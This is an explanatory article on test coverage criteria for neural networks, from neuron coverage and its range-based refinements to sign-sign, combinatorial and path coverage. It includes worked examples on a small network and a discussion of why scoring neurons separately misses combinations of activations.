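# Testing neural networks by covering hidden features instead of neurons

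## What test coverage means for a neural network

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests exercises. Software engineers have long used it to find the parts of a program that no test has reached. Since 2017, researchers have tried to apply the idea to neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using many numbers, called weights, tuned on examples during training. A network's test suite is the set of inputs that testers run it on.

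Developers usually judge a network by holding back part of their labelled data before training, running the finished network on it, and reporting the share of right answers. This accuracy describes how often the network is right on those inputs and others like them, but not how it behaves on different ones. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) deliberately gave a classifier of handwritten digits a badly written loss function (the formula that scores its errors during training), then trained it to 98% accuracy on held-out images. They checked that no image in the data set caused a numerical error. Their tool then altered images at random and quickly found some for which the computation returned no valid number. Because the fault was planted, the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are, but it does show that a network can score well on a whole dataset and still have a serious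 fault. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) describe the inputs that matter here as corner cases, which are rare, mostly missing from test sets of ordinary size, and expensive to collect and label.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neuron takes in several numbers and outputs one, called its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes this weighted sum through a fixed function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

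A cut-down version of an example in Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, shows the arithmetic. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of three neurons, with all biases at zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−2x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

Three output sums then give a score to each of three classes, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer:

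- A = 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃
- B = 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃
- C = −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃

For the input (0.1, 0), the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1, so the activations are 0.4, 0 and 0. The scores are 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4, and the answer is B. For (0, 1), the activations are 1, 0 and 1, the scores are 3, −2 and 8, and the answer is C.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

This arithmetic doesn't show whether B was the right answer. To find out, a tester needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the output on a given test is correct. The obvious oracle is a label written by a person. People can label a fixed test set, but they can't keep up with a program that generates thousands of inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that confidence in a language model, whose output can change with small changes in wording, often requires tests on millions of inputs, more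 than annotators can feasibly label. In some fields, even one label is hard to get. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, point out that a security professional may have to execute a suspicious file to find out whether it is malicious.

Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage with their tool DeepXplore, found errors without human checking by comparing several networks built for the same task. If the networks disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. Starting from 2,000 ordinary test images, DeepXplore generated 1,968 inputs that exposed disagreements for a digit classifier with 98.59% accuracy on the test set.

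The comparison fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues think this unlikely, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That seems too optimistic for their own digit classifiers, which had all learned from the same 60,000 images, so a gap in that data could easily produce a shared error. The comparison can also fail when networks are very similar. DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 iterations between two networks whose training sets differed by a single image.

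The other common substitute, metamorphic testing, needs only one network. The tester changes the input in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged or alter it predictably, then checks whether the output follows that rule, called a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains this with the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x, a sine program whose outputs violate the equation has a bug, even if nobody knows the correct value of either side. For a self-driving car, the steering angle on the same stretch of road should be approximately the same in fine weather and in rain.

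"Approximately" causes most of the trouble. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied blur, fog, rain and other changes to the camera images of three steering networks. A rule that demanded identical angles would have flagged many harmless wobbles, while a very loose one would have let real errors through. They settled on

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the labelled angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester sets. (So this version still borrows a label, though only the one that the original image already had.) They also declined to report bugs for changes such as a 30-degree rotation, after which it is no longer clear what the right angle would be.

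For language the false alarms are worse. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2), with relations such as "a paraphrase should not change the output". The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average. The group examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors, partly because some paraphrases had changed the meaning. Fault counts that rely on this kind of oracle need to be discounted accordingly. The tests also miss some errors, because a network that is wrong in the same way about the original and the altered version passes.

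Much of the literature on coverage looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong. This work treats a change as harmless if it is small. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, describe the oracle in their tool DeepConcolic. It compares a new input with a nearby test that the network is known to classify correctly, and rejects the new input if, for example, the largest change to any single pixel exceeds a set limit. If the new input is close enough and the two answers differ, the tool has found an adversarial example. Vekariya and colleagues drop such strict limits, since fog or motion blur alters nearly every pixel but leaves a picture that a driver would still recognise.

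### Why code coverage says little here

In an ordinary program, the logic is in the code. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test has run, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes of the program's if-statements that at least one test has taken. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit value. A random test hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a coverage report immediately shows that no test has run the line with the bug.

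Safety-critical industries use stricter coverage measures. Guidance for avionics software uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In an example from Sun and colleagues, four tests are enough to do this for the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". None of these measures proves a program correct, since a line can run and still compute the wrong thing. They are mostly useful for finding code that no test has run.

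The same report gives almost no information about a neural network. The program for the small network above performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input. Changing the weight 4 to −4 makes the input (0.1, 0) produce zero at all three hidden neurons and for every class, without changing any code. Real implementations contain if-statements, but Odena and Goodfellow observe that many of these depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the architecture fixes, so the path through the code hardly varies with the input.

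Pei and colleagues measured line coverage in 15 networks for five kinds of data (handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps), running each on ten randomly chosen test inputs. Coverage was 100% for all 15, and for most of them a single input was enough.

A coverage criterion for neural networks therefore divides a network's internal activity, rather than its code, into units and counts how many of them a test suite exercises. A unit can be a neuron or a hidden feature, which is a quantity computed from many activations at once.

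### Scoring a suite and steering a search

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, distinguishes two uses of a coverage criterion. One is scoring an existing test suite to judge whether it is thorough enough. The other is steering the search for new tests towards activity that the suite has not yet exercised. A criterion can be good for steering the search but bad for scoring a suite, though papers often treat the two uses as one.

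*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coverage score must meet three requirements. Adding tests must never lower it, the order of the tests must not affect it, and it must have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. The paper criticizes Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023 that measures how widely the activations in each layer spread out and how they vary together. Suppose two tests give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The inventors of Neural Coverage had proposed ignoring any test that fails to raise the score, but then the order matters. The final score is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order of evaluation could lower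 the score by up to 10.42%. They accept that the measure can still guide a test generator, which only needs a score to increase.

If a coverage criterion treats every new combination of activations as new coverage, almost any input counts as progress, and the search for test inputs has no direction. Odena and Goodfellow avoid this by recording the activations of each input they keep, and counting a new input as new coverage only if its activations are farther than a set distance from all of those. A criterion that a handful of inputs can fully cover is no better, because the search soon has no new coverage to find.

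The second use also depends on an assumption, which Guo and colleagues state openly, that exercising more of a network's internal activity makes a tester more likely to find errors. This is an empirical claim, and defining a criterion does not establish it.

### The generation loop

Tools that generate tests under the guidance of coverage mostly follow a common pattern, which comes down to five steps.

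1. Measure. Run the current suite through the network and record which units it exercises.
2. Choose a test target, meaning an unexercised unit that the next input should reach.
3. Alter a seed input, an existing test, so that the altered version exercises the target.
4. Check the result with the oracle: is the new input still realistic, and is the network's answer right?
5. Update the suite and the coverage record, and start again, until coverage reaches a chosen level or the computing budget runs out.

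The small network is simple enough to work through this by hand. Suppose the criterion counts a hidden neuron as exercised if its activation exceeds zero on at least one test, and the suite contains only the input (0.1, 0), for which the correct answer is B.

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Scores for A, B, C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 | B |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | −0.8, 2.1, 0.5 | B |
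| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7, 0, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.1, 1.1 | A |

The seed exercises one neuron of three. The generator next targets h₂, whose weighted sum is −2x₂, by lowering x₂ slightly. The input (0.1, −0.1) gives h₂ an activation of 0.2. The answer is still B, so the test passes and coverage rises to two of three. The remaining neuron, h₃, has the weighted sum −x₁ + x₂, which is positive when x₂ exceeds x₁. The input (0.1, 0.3) meets this condition, and the answer switches to A. If the oracle treats a change of 0.3 in one input as harmless, the switch is a fault and the loop has found an adversarial example. If the limit is 0.1, the oracle rejects the input, and the generator has to look for a closer one that exercises h₃.

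In a real network, nobody can work out the right alteration from the weights like this, and tools differ mainly in how they find it. DeepConcolic searches for an input that meets each explicit target, for example by solving linear constraints or following gradients (the rates at which the network's internal values change as the input changes). Fuzzers, a family of tools that alter inputs at random, skip this search and keep any altered input that happens to exercise something new. Coverage still matters to them because, as *DeepHunter* (2018) explains, a fuzzer without that feedback fills its queue with inputs that add nothing, and the promising ones get lost among them.

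The choice of seeds makes a large difference. Vekariya and colleagues start only from inputs that the network classifies correctly, since one that is already misclassified needs no search. The share of available seeds that ever led to a misclassified input was 7% with TensorFuzz's rule for picking seeds, 65% with DeepHunter's, and 78% with their own rule, which spreads the effort more evenly.

The measuring step can also be slow, because the tool repeats it for every batch of new inputs. Across the four image data sets in the same study, an average run took about two hours with the fastest criterion, which relies mainly on the average internal representation of each class, and more than two days with the slowest, which tracks sections of every neuron's range of activations.

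## Neuron coverage and its refinements

Researchers proposed the best-known coverage criteria for neural networks between 2017 and 2019, and those criteria share one form, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, write out in general terms. A criterion needs a set of units U and a rule φ. For the criteria in this section, φ equals 1 if the test suite T exercises a unit and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of units exercised:

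coverage(T) = Σ φ(u, T) / |U|

The sum is over every unit u, and |U| is the number of units. Depending on the criterion, a unit may be a neuron, a section of a neuron's range or a pair of neurons.

The small network from the previous section is enough to compute the main criteria by hand. Four tests give its three hidden neurons these activations:

| Test | Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
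| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, the 2017 criterion behind DeepXplore, treats each neuron as a unit. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. (The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all x", which would require every test to activate the neuron, but their experiments use "at least one".)

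With t = 0, the four tests cover all three neurons, so the score is 100%. With t = 0.5, h₂ is no longer covered and the score is 67%. With t = 0.75, the score is 0%, although neither the network nor the tests have changed.

Layers can work on very different numerical scales, so Pei and colleagues rescaled activations in some networks before applying the threshold. For each input, they subtracted the smallest activation in the layer and divided by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The most active neuron in a layer therefore always gets the value 1, however weak its activation was. Test 2 gives 1, 0.67 and 0 instead of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Over all four tests, the score rises from 67% to 100% at t = 0.5, and from 0% to 67% at t = 0.75. A neuron coverage figure therefore means little without both the threshold and the scaling.

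### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore looks for inputs on which several networks disagree and tries to activate new neurons at the same time. It starts from a seed input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network Fⱼ at random, and alters the input x to increase this quantity:

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The sum runs over all the networks except Fⱼ, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The term fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n, which the tool picks at random at each step from the neurons that no test has yet activated. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

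Suppose two networks both give "car" a probability of 0.9, and λ₁ = 1. The first two terms then cancel. If an alteration lowers the probability to 0.3 in Fⱼ but only to 0.8 in the other network, these terms add up to 0.5, and the networks are close to disagreeing or already do. The last term rewards pushing the chosen neuron towards its threshold. A larger λ₂ makes the search cover more neurons but find fewer disagreements.

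DeepXplore finds the right alteration by repeatedly computing the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the input and taking a small step in that direction. Training uses much the same calculation, but DeepXplore changes the input and holds the weights fixed instead of the other way around.

Before each step, DeepXplore adjusts the gradient to keep the input realistic. To imitate a change of lighting, for example, it brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. In an Android app, it only adds entries to the manifest, the file that lists permissions and components, so the app keeps its functions. Once the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the input and moves on to another seed.

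### The case for neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues compared a neuron to a statement in a program, since each transforms the output of earlier ones and passes on the result. They also cited research suggesting that individual neurons tend to detect particular features of the input independently. If that is right, a neuron that no test has activated represents a learned rule that no test has checked. Their example is a network that separates faces from cars and has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". Ordinary tests will rarely include a clown, so they won't reveal that the network mistakes a red nose for a car. The example is slightly awkward because the error depends on both neurons being active together, and neuron coverage counts them separately. They also noted that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

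In their experiments, ten random test inputs ran every line of code but covered less than 34% of the neurons in each of the 15 networks. The full test set of 10,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7% of the 52 neurons in a network called LeNet-1, 76.4% of the 148 in LeNet-4 and 83.6% of the 268 in LeNet-5. The threshold for these figures was 0.75, with activations rescaled as above. Other results in the same paper use a threshold of 0 or 0.25, so they are not comparable with these percentages.

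Another experiment tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. In LeNet-5, an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. The difference supports the idea that the set of active neurons carries information about what the network is doing, but it doesn't establish that each neuron stands for a separate rule.

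Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore from 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times each. Including the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but the generated images became more diverse by their measure. In the first run, diversity rose from 237.9 to 283.3, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues considered this drop acceptable because a tool can produce any number of near-identical failures by making tiny changes to one image. The argument is sound, but the measure of diversity is weak. It is the average distance between a generated image and its seed, so a higher value shows that the images changed more, not that they exposed a wider range of errors.

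Pei and colleagues meant neuron coverage to estimate how much of a network's learned logic the tests had exercised, and they said plainly that DeepXplore could not guarantee any safety property. Full coverage was easy to reach. With nine seeds, DeepXplore took less than eight seconds to cover every neuron it counted in each MNIST network. Pei and colleagues had excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

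### Ranges in place of a single threshold

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons have large activations that hardly vary, while others stay near zero, so a threshold that suits one kind is useless for the other. They also objected to rescaling activations separately for each input. In the worked example, an activation of 0.2 becomes 0.67 in test 2 but 0.29 in test 3, so the same activation can pass a threshold in one test and miss it in the other.

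To solve this, they recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data, lowₙ and highₙ. They called the range between these values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. In the example, suppose h₁ ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and h₂ and h₃ from 0 to 0.5.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of all k × |N| sections that at least one test reaches. With k = 2, the tests reach both halves of h₁'s range but only the lower halves of h₂'s and h₃'s, so they cover four of six sections, or 67%. With k = 4, they cover seven of twelve, or 58%. With k = 1,000, they cover eight of 3,000, or 0.27%.

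A test suite can't cover more sections of a neuron's range than it has tests, so for large k the score partly measures the size of the suite. When Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through LeNet-1, coverage was 64.5% with k = 1,000 and 37.3% with k = 10,000. Full coverage with k = 10,000 would have required each image to fall in a different section of every neuron's range.

**Neuron boundary coverage** counts two units per neuron, one for activations below lowₙ and one for activations above highₙ. In the example, only test 4 leaves a training range, by raising h₃ to 0.6, so the score is one of six, or 17%. **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper unit, which gives one of three, or 33%. A ReLU neuron whose lowest training activation is zero cannot fall below that value, so boundary coverage in this example cannot exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues also found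 the lower regions generally harder to reach and suggested ReLU as the reason.

By definition, the training data cover none of these outer regions. A test that reaches one is therefore unusual for the network, but it may be a rare real case or an image no camera would produce. Scores also depend heavily on where the boundary lies. In LeNet-4, strong neuron activation coverage fell from 13.5% to 0.7% when Ma and colleagues raised each neuron's upper limit by one standard deviation of its activations.

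**Top-k neuron coverage** ignores the size of an activation and looks at its rank within the layer. A neuron counts as covered if it is among the k most active neurons in its layer on at least one test. With k = 1, the four tests cover h₁ and h₃, or 67%. With k = 2, test 2 adds h₂ and the score reaches 100%. (A related measure counts the distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers. On 5,000 photographs, a large image classifier produced 4,999 of them even with k = 1, so nearly every image counted as new.)

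Ma and colleagues then added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. Neuron coverage barely changed at any of four thresholds, while scores on their own criteria mostly rose. For LeNet-4, one type of adversarial example raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%. They took this to suggest that higher coverage gives a better chance of finding defects. However, the enlarged MNIST suites had 20,000 images instead of 10,000, and adding 10,000 ordinary images would probably have raised some of these scores too. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the rise came from the images being adversarial.

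### Sign-sign coverage

Another group worked in parallel on a criterion modelled on MC/DC, the avionics measure that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise. For a neuron a and a neuron b in the next layer, sign-sign coverage requires two tests between which

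- the sign of a changes,
- no other neuron in a's layer changes sign, and
- the sign of b changes.

The score is the share of the pairs (a, b) for which the suite contains two suitable tests. In each pair, a and b can be single neurons or groups of neurons.

In the small network, the sums A, B and C can serve as the next layer, which makes nine pairs. Tests 1 and 2 give h₁, h₂ and h₃ the signs +, + and −, and tests 3 and 4 give them +, − and +. Between any two tests, either no hidden sign changes or two do. Sign-sign coverage is therefore zero, although the four tests reach 100% neuron coverage at t = 0.

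The input (0, −1), from an example by Sun and colleagues, gives weighted sums of −1, 2 and −1. Only h₁ has a different sign than in test 1. In the next layer, A changes from 0.8 to −14 and C from −0.4 to 8, while B stays positive. Adding this input to the suite brings its coverage to two of the nine pairs, (h₁, A) and (h₁, C), or 22%.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a test suite with full sign-sign coverage covers every hidden neuron, so full sign-sign coverage is at least as demanding as full neuron coverage. They added three variants that replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value, where the tester decides what counts as large.

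Ordinary test sets rarely contain the necessary pairs, so Sun and colleagues generated them. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, so a linear programming solver can search for the closest input that makes the required change. On ten small MNIST networks, the generated pairs achieved sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, which they counted as bugs.

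### The same test sets under different criteria

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) computed all these criteria with one tool in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. For sign-sign coverage, they grouped neurons into larger blocks to keep the computation manageable. The table gives some of their scores, in percent, for each network's standard test set. ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

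| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
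| Sign-sign | 5.8 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

The threshold also changes how the networks rank. LeNet-1 and ResNet20 have perfect neuron coverage at t = 0, but the lowest coverage of the four at t = 0.75. A developer could therefore call the same ResNet20 test set complete or very poor, depending on the threshold. The score for LeNet-1 at t = 0.75 is far below the 57.7% that Pei and colleagues reported for the same architecture and threshold. Usman and colleagues used a less accurate copy of the network, and details such as scaling may also differ.

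In LeNet-5, both neuron coverage and top-k coverage reached their maximum after about a tenth of the test set, while the k-multisection and boundary scores kept rising. Usman and colleagues therefore preferred the finer criteria, since their scores can still increase with tests that add nothing to neuron coverage.

The amount of computation required has also affected which criteria researchers use. Sign-sign coverage compares pairs of tests, so doubling the suite roughly quadruples the work. When Ren and colleagues tested coverage criteria on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, they kept neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong neuron activation coverage, but left out top-k and sign-sign coverage because they required too much computation.

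## Why covering every neuron can miss behaviour

Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage all record which activations each neuron produced, but not which activations occurred together. The argument that this loses something important has two premises:

1. What a network does with an input depends on combinations of activations.
2. These criteria score each neuron separately.

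If both claims are true, two test suites can get the same score while exercising different behaviour. The claim about scoring is true by definition, but the one about combinations needs evidence because it is about how networks work.

### A counterexample with two neurons

For example, a layer might have two neurons, a and b, whose activations both ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. Suite A has two tests, which produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suite B's two tests produce (0, 1) and (1, 0).

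In both suites, a and b each take the values 0 and 1. Both suites therefore score 100% on two-section coverage, and 100% on neuron coverage at any threshold from 0 up to just below 1. With finer sections, the scores are still equal. At k = 1,000, each suite reaches two sections per neuron and scores 0.2%. All these criteria use only the set of values that each neuron took, and those sets are identical in A and B, so the two suites score the same whatever threshold, k or boundary is chosen.

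The next layer can easily tell them apart. Suppose it contains the neurons s = ReLU(a + b) and r = ReLU(a + b − 1):

| Suite | a, b | s | r | s − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the network answers wrongly whenever r is above zero, the fault occurs only when a and b are both on, and only suite A reveals it. If the network instead answers wrongly whenever s − 2r equals 1, exactly one of them must be on, so the fault shows up only in suite B. Neither fault requires anything unusual, since a later neuron can compute s − 2r as an ordinary weighted sum. A tester who stopped at 100% coverage with either suite would miss one of the faults.

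The share of combinations that full coverage of each neuron can miss grows quickly with more sections or more neurons. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, 1,000 tests can reach all 1,000 sections of both neurons but only 1,000 of the million joint cells, or 0.1%. With ten neurons that are either on or off, two tests (all off and all on) cover both sections of every neuron but leave 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations untested.

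The example proves that equal scores don't guarantee equal testing, but the difference may not matter for a particular network. If every realistic input turned a and b on together, suite B could not exist and scoring the neurons separately would lose nothing.

### Evidence that combinations matter

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tested the two-neuron case on real networks. They extended a network containing a two-neuron layer into three models and trained them all on handwritten digits. One model generated random digits, another generated a requested digit, and the third classified digits. When they plotted the classifier's two activations against each other, each digit formed a region with its own shape. The two neurons rose together for the digit 1, while one fell as the other rose for the digit 9. Suites A and B differ in the same way, and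 here that difference helps to separate two classes. They note that rotating the region for the digit 7 by 90 degrees would hardly affect coverage under the older criteria.

They also object to calling a neuron inactive when its activation is below a threshold. The next layer still receives that activation, so the neuron can affect the answer. In contrast, a line of code that no test runs has no effect on any test.

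Real test suites reach full neuron coverage about as easily as the toy ones do. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that 25 randomly selected MNIST images gave close to 100% neuron coverage of a digit classifier. That many images can show only a small fraction of the ways people write the ten digits.

Older evidence on what single neurons represent comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy's group looked for the held-out images that most strongly activated a given neuron. These images usually had something recognisable in common, which researchers had taken as a sign that the neuron detected that property. The group then repeated the search with a random direction, which is a sum of all the layer's activations with randomly chosen weights. The highest-scoring images also had something in common. The group concluded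 that individual neurons were no more useful for understanding the layer than random mixtures of neurons. The test's weakness is that people judged the similarity by eye, and people are good at finding a theme in any small set of pictures.

Later work explains why a network might spread its features over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five input features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network kept all five by giving them five directions in the plane, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature causes small errors in the readings of the others, but these errors do little harm if features seldom occur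 together. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Researchers train sparse autoencoders because of it. These are second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the open language models it examined were in strong superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. It treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. Some overlap was inevitable, because the models' vocabularies are much larger than their layers are wide. It is more informative that the models gave all those tokens usable directions instead of keeping only the common ones.

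Superposition creates a problem for coverage even before combinations are considered. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neuron coverage can count this neuron as exercised after one photograph of a cat, even if the test suite contains no cars. To know which feature activated the neuron, a tester has to look at the other neurons active at the same time.

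### Neurons that do have a clear meaning

Not all neurons are like this. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.9%.

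In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested Szegedy's conclusion more directly. They compared the regions of an image that activated each unit with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "dog", and counted the units that matched a concept well. Then they rotated the layer, replacing its units with mixtures of units that carried the same information. Far fewer mixtures than units matched a concept. So individual units in that network were not just arbitrary directions, and the strong reading of the 2013 result is probably wrong.

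If a tester knows that a neuron tracks sentiment, covering both ends of its range shows that the suite contains both praise and complaints. Clear meanings also make gaps in coverage easier to understand. But separate scores for each neuron still don't show whether the suite tests combinations. Even if a and b in the counterexample were perfect detectors of "red" and "nose", as in Pei and colleagues' clown example, the fault would still need both at once.

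### Counting combinations and paths

The obvious response is to measure coverage of combinations of neurons. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) borrows a method from software testing, where testers who can't try every combination of settings try every combination of values for any two or three of them. The paper treats each neuron as on or off, so each group of t neurons in a layer has 2ᵗ possible states. **Sparse coverage** is the share of these groups for which the test suite has produced every state, and **dense coverage** is the share of all states, across all groups, that the suite has produced.

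The paper's example has four neurons, so it has six pairs. The suite produces all four states for four of the pairs and only two states for each of the other two. Sparse coverage is 4/6, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%.

Suites A and B each produce two of the four states of the pair (a, b), so each has a dense coverage of 50%. The scores are still equal, but they no longer suggest that either suite is complete. The criterion also lists the missing states. For suite A these are "a off, b on" and "a on, b off", and a generator can target either one next.

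The trouble is the length of the list. A layer with n neurons has

C(n, t) · 2ᵗ

states to cover, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t neurons out of n. For n = 1,000, this gives about two million states for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples. For all the neurons together it gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ren and colleagues class the method as exponential and left it out of their experiments on language models.

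That label is slightly too strong for pairs, since two million states are manageable and each test produces one state of every pair. If a tester could set each neuron freely, 14 well-chosen tests would produce every state of every pair among 1,000 neurons. In practice the tester can choose only the input, and has to find one that produces the missing state or decide that none exists. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* left open whether the method would work for large networks.

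The counterexample also applies to pairwise coverage. With three neurons, take the four tests (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Every pair of neurons goes through all four of its states, so sparse and dense pairwise coverage are both 100%. But no test turns on all three neurons, or exactly one. The other four combinations also give 100% pairwise coverage and share no test with the first suite. The same construction works for any t, because t + 1 neurons allow two such suites. Increasing t therefore takes steeply more testing effort and can still miss behaviour that depends on larger combinations.

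Other criteria count combinations across layers. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) uses triplets made of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires the test suite to produce every pairwise state within each triplet. This was meant to capture both the combinations within a layer and their effect on the next. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have about 500 million such triplets. In the paper's experiment, ten random inputs achieved 8.9% coverage, so the criterion is at least much harder to saturate than neuron coverage.

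Path coverage follows one neuron per layer through k successive layers. Guo and colleagues trace it to a 2019 method called DeepPath, which counts a path as covered in a given state when a test produces exactly that sequence of on and off neurons. For a network with l layers of n₁, n₂, …, nₗ neurons, the number of states is

Σ nᵢ · nᵢ₊₁ · … · nᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ · 2ᵏ

where the sum runs over every possible starting layer i, from 1 to l − k + 1. Three layers of 1,000 neurons have eight billion states for k = 3. Even this list leaves out combinations within a layer, because a path never contains two neurons from the same layer.

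*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) shortens the list of neurons to cover by keeping only those that matter for a decision. The method passes the network's score for its chosen class backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons according to how much each contributed. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's critical decision path. Xie and colleagues extract this path for every training example, group similar paths within each class into clusters, and merge each cluster into one representative path. A new test adds coverage if its path, or the activations along it, differ from the representative by an amount no earlier test has shown.

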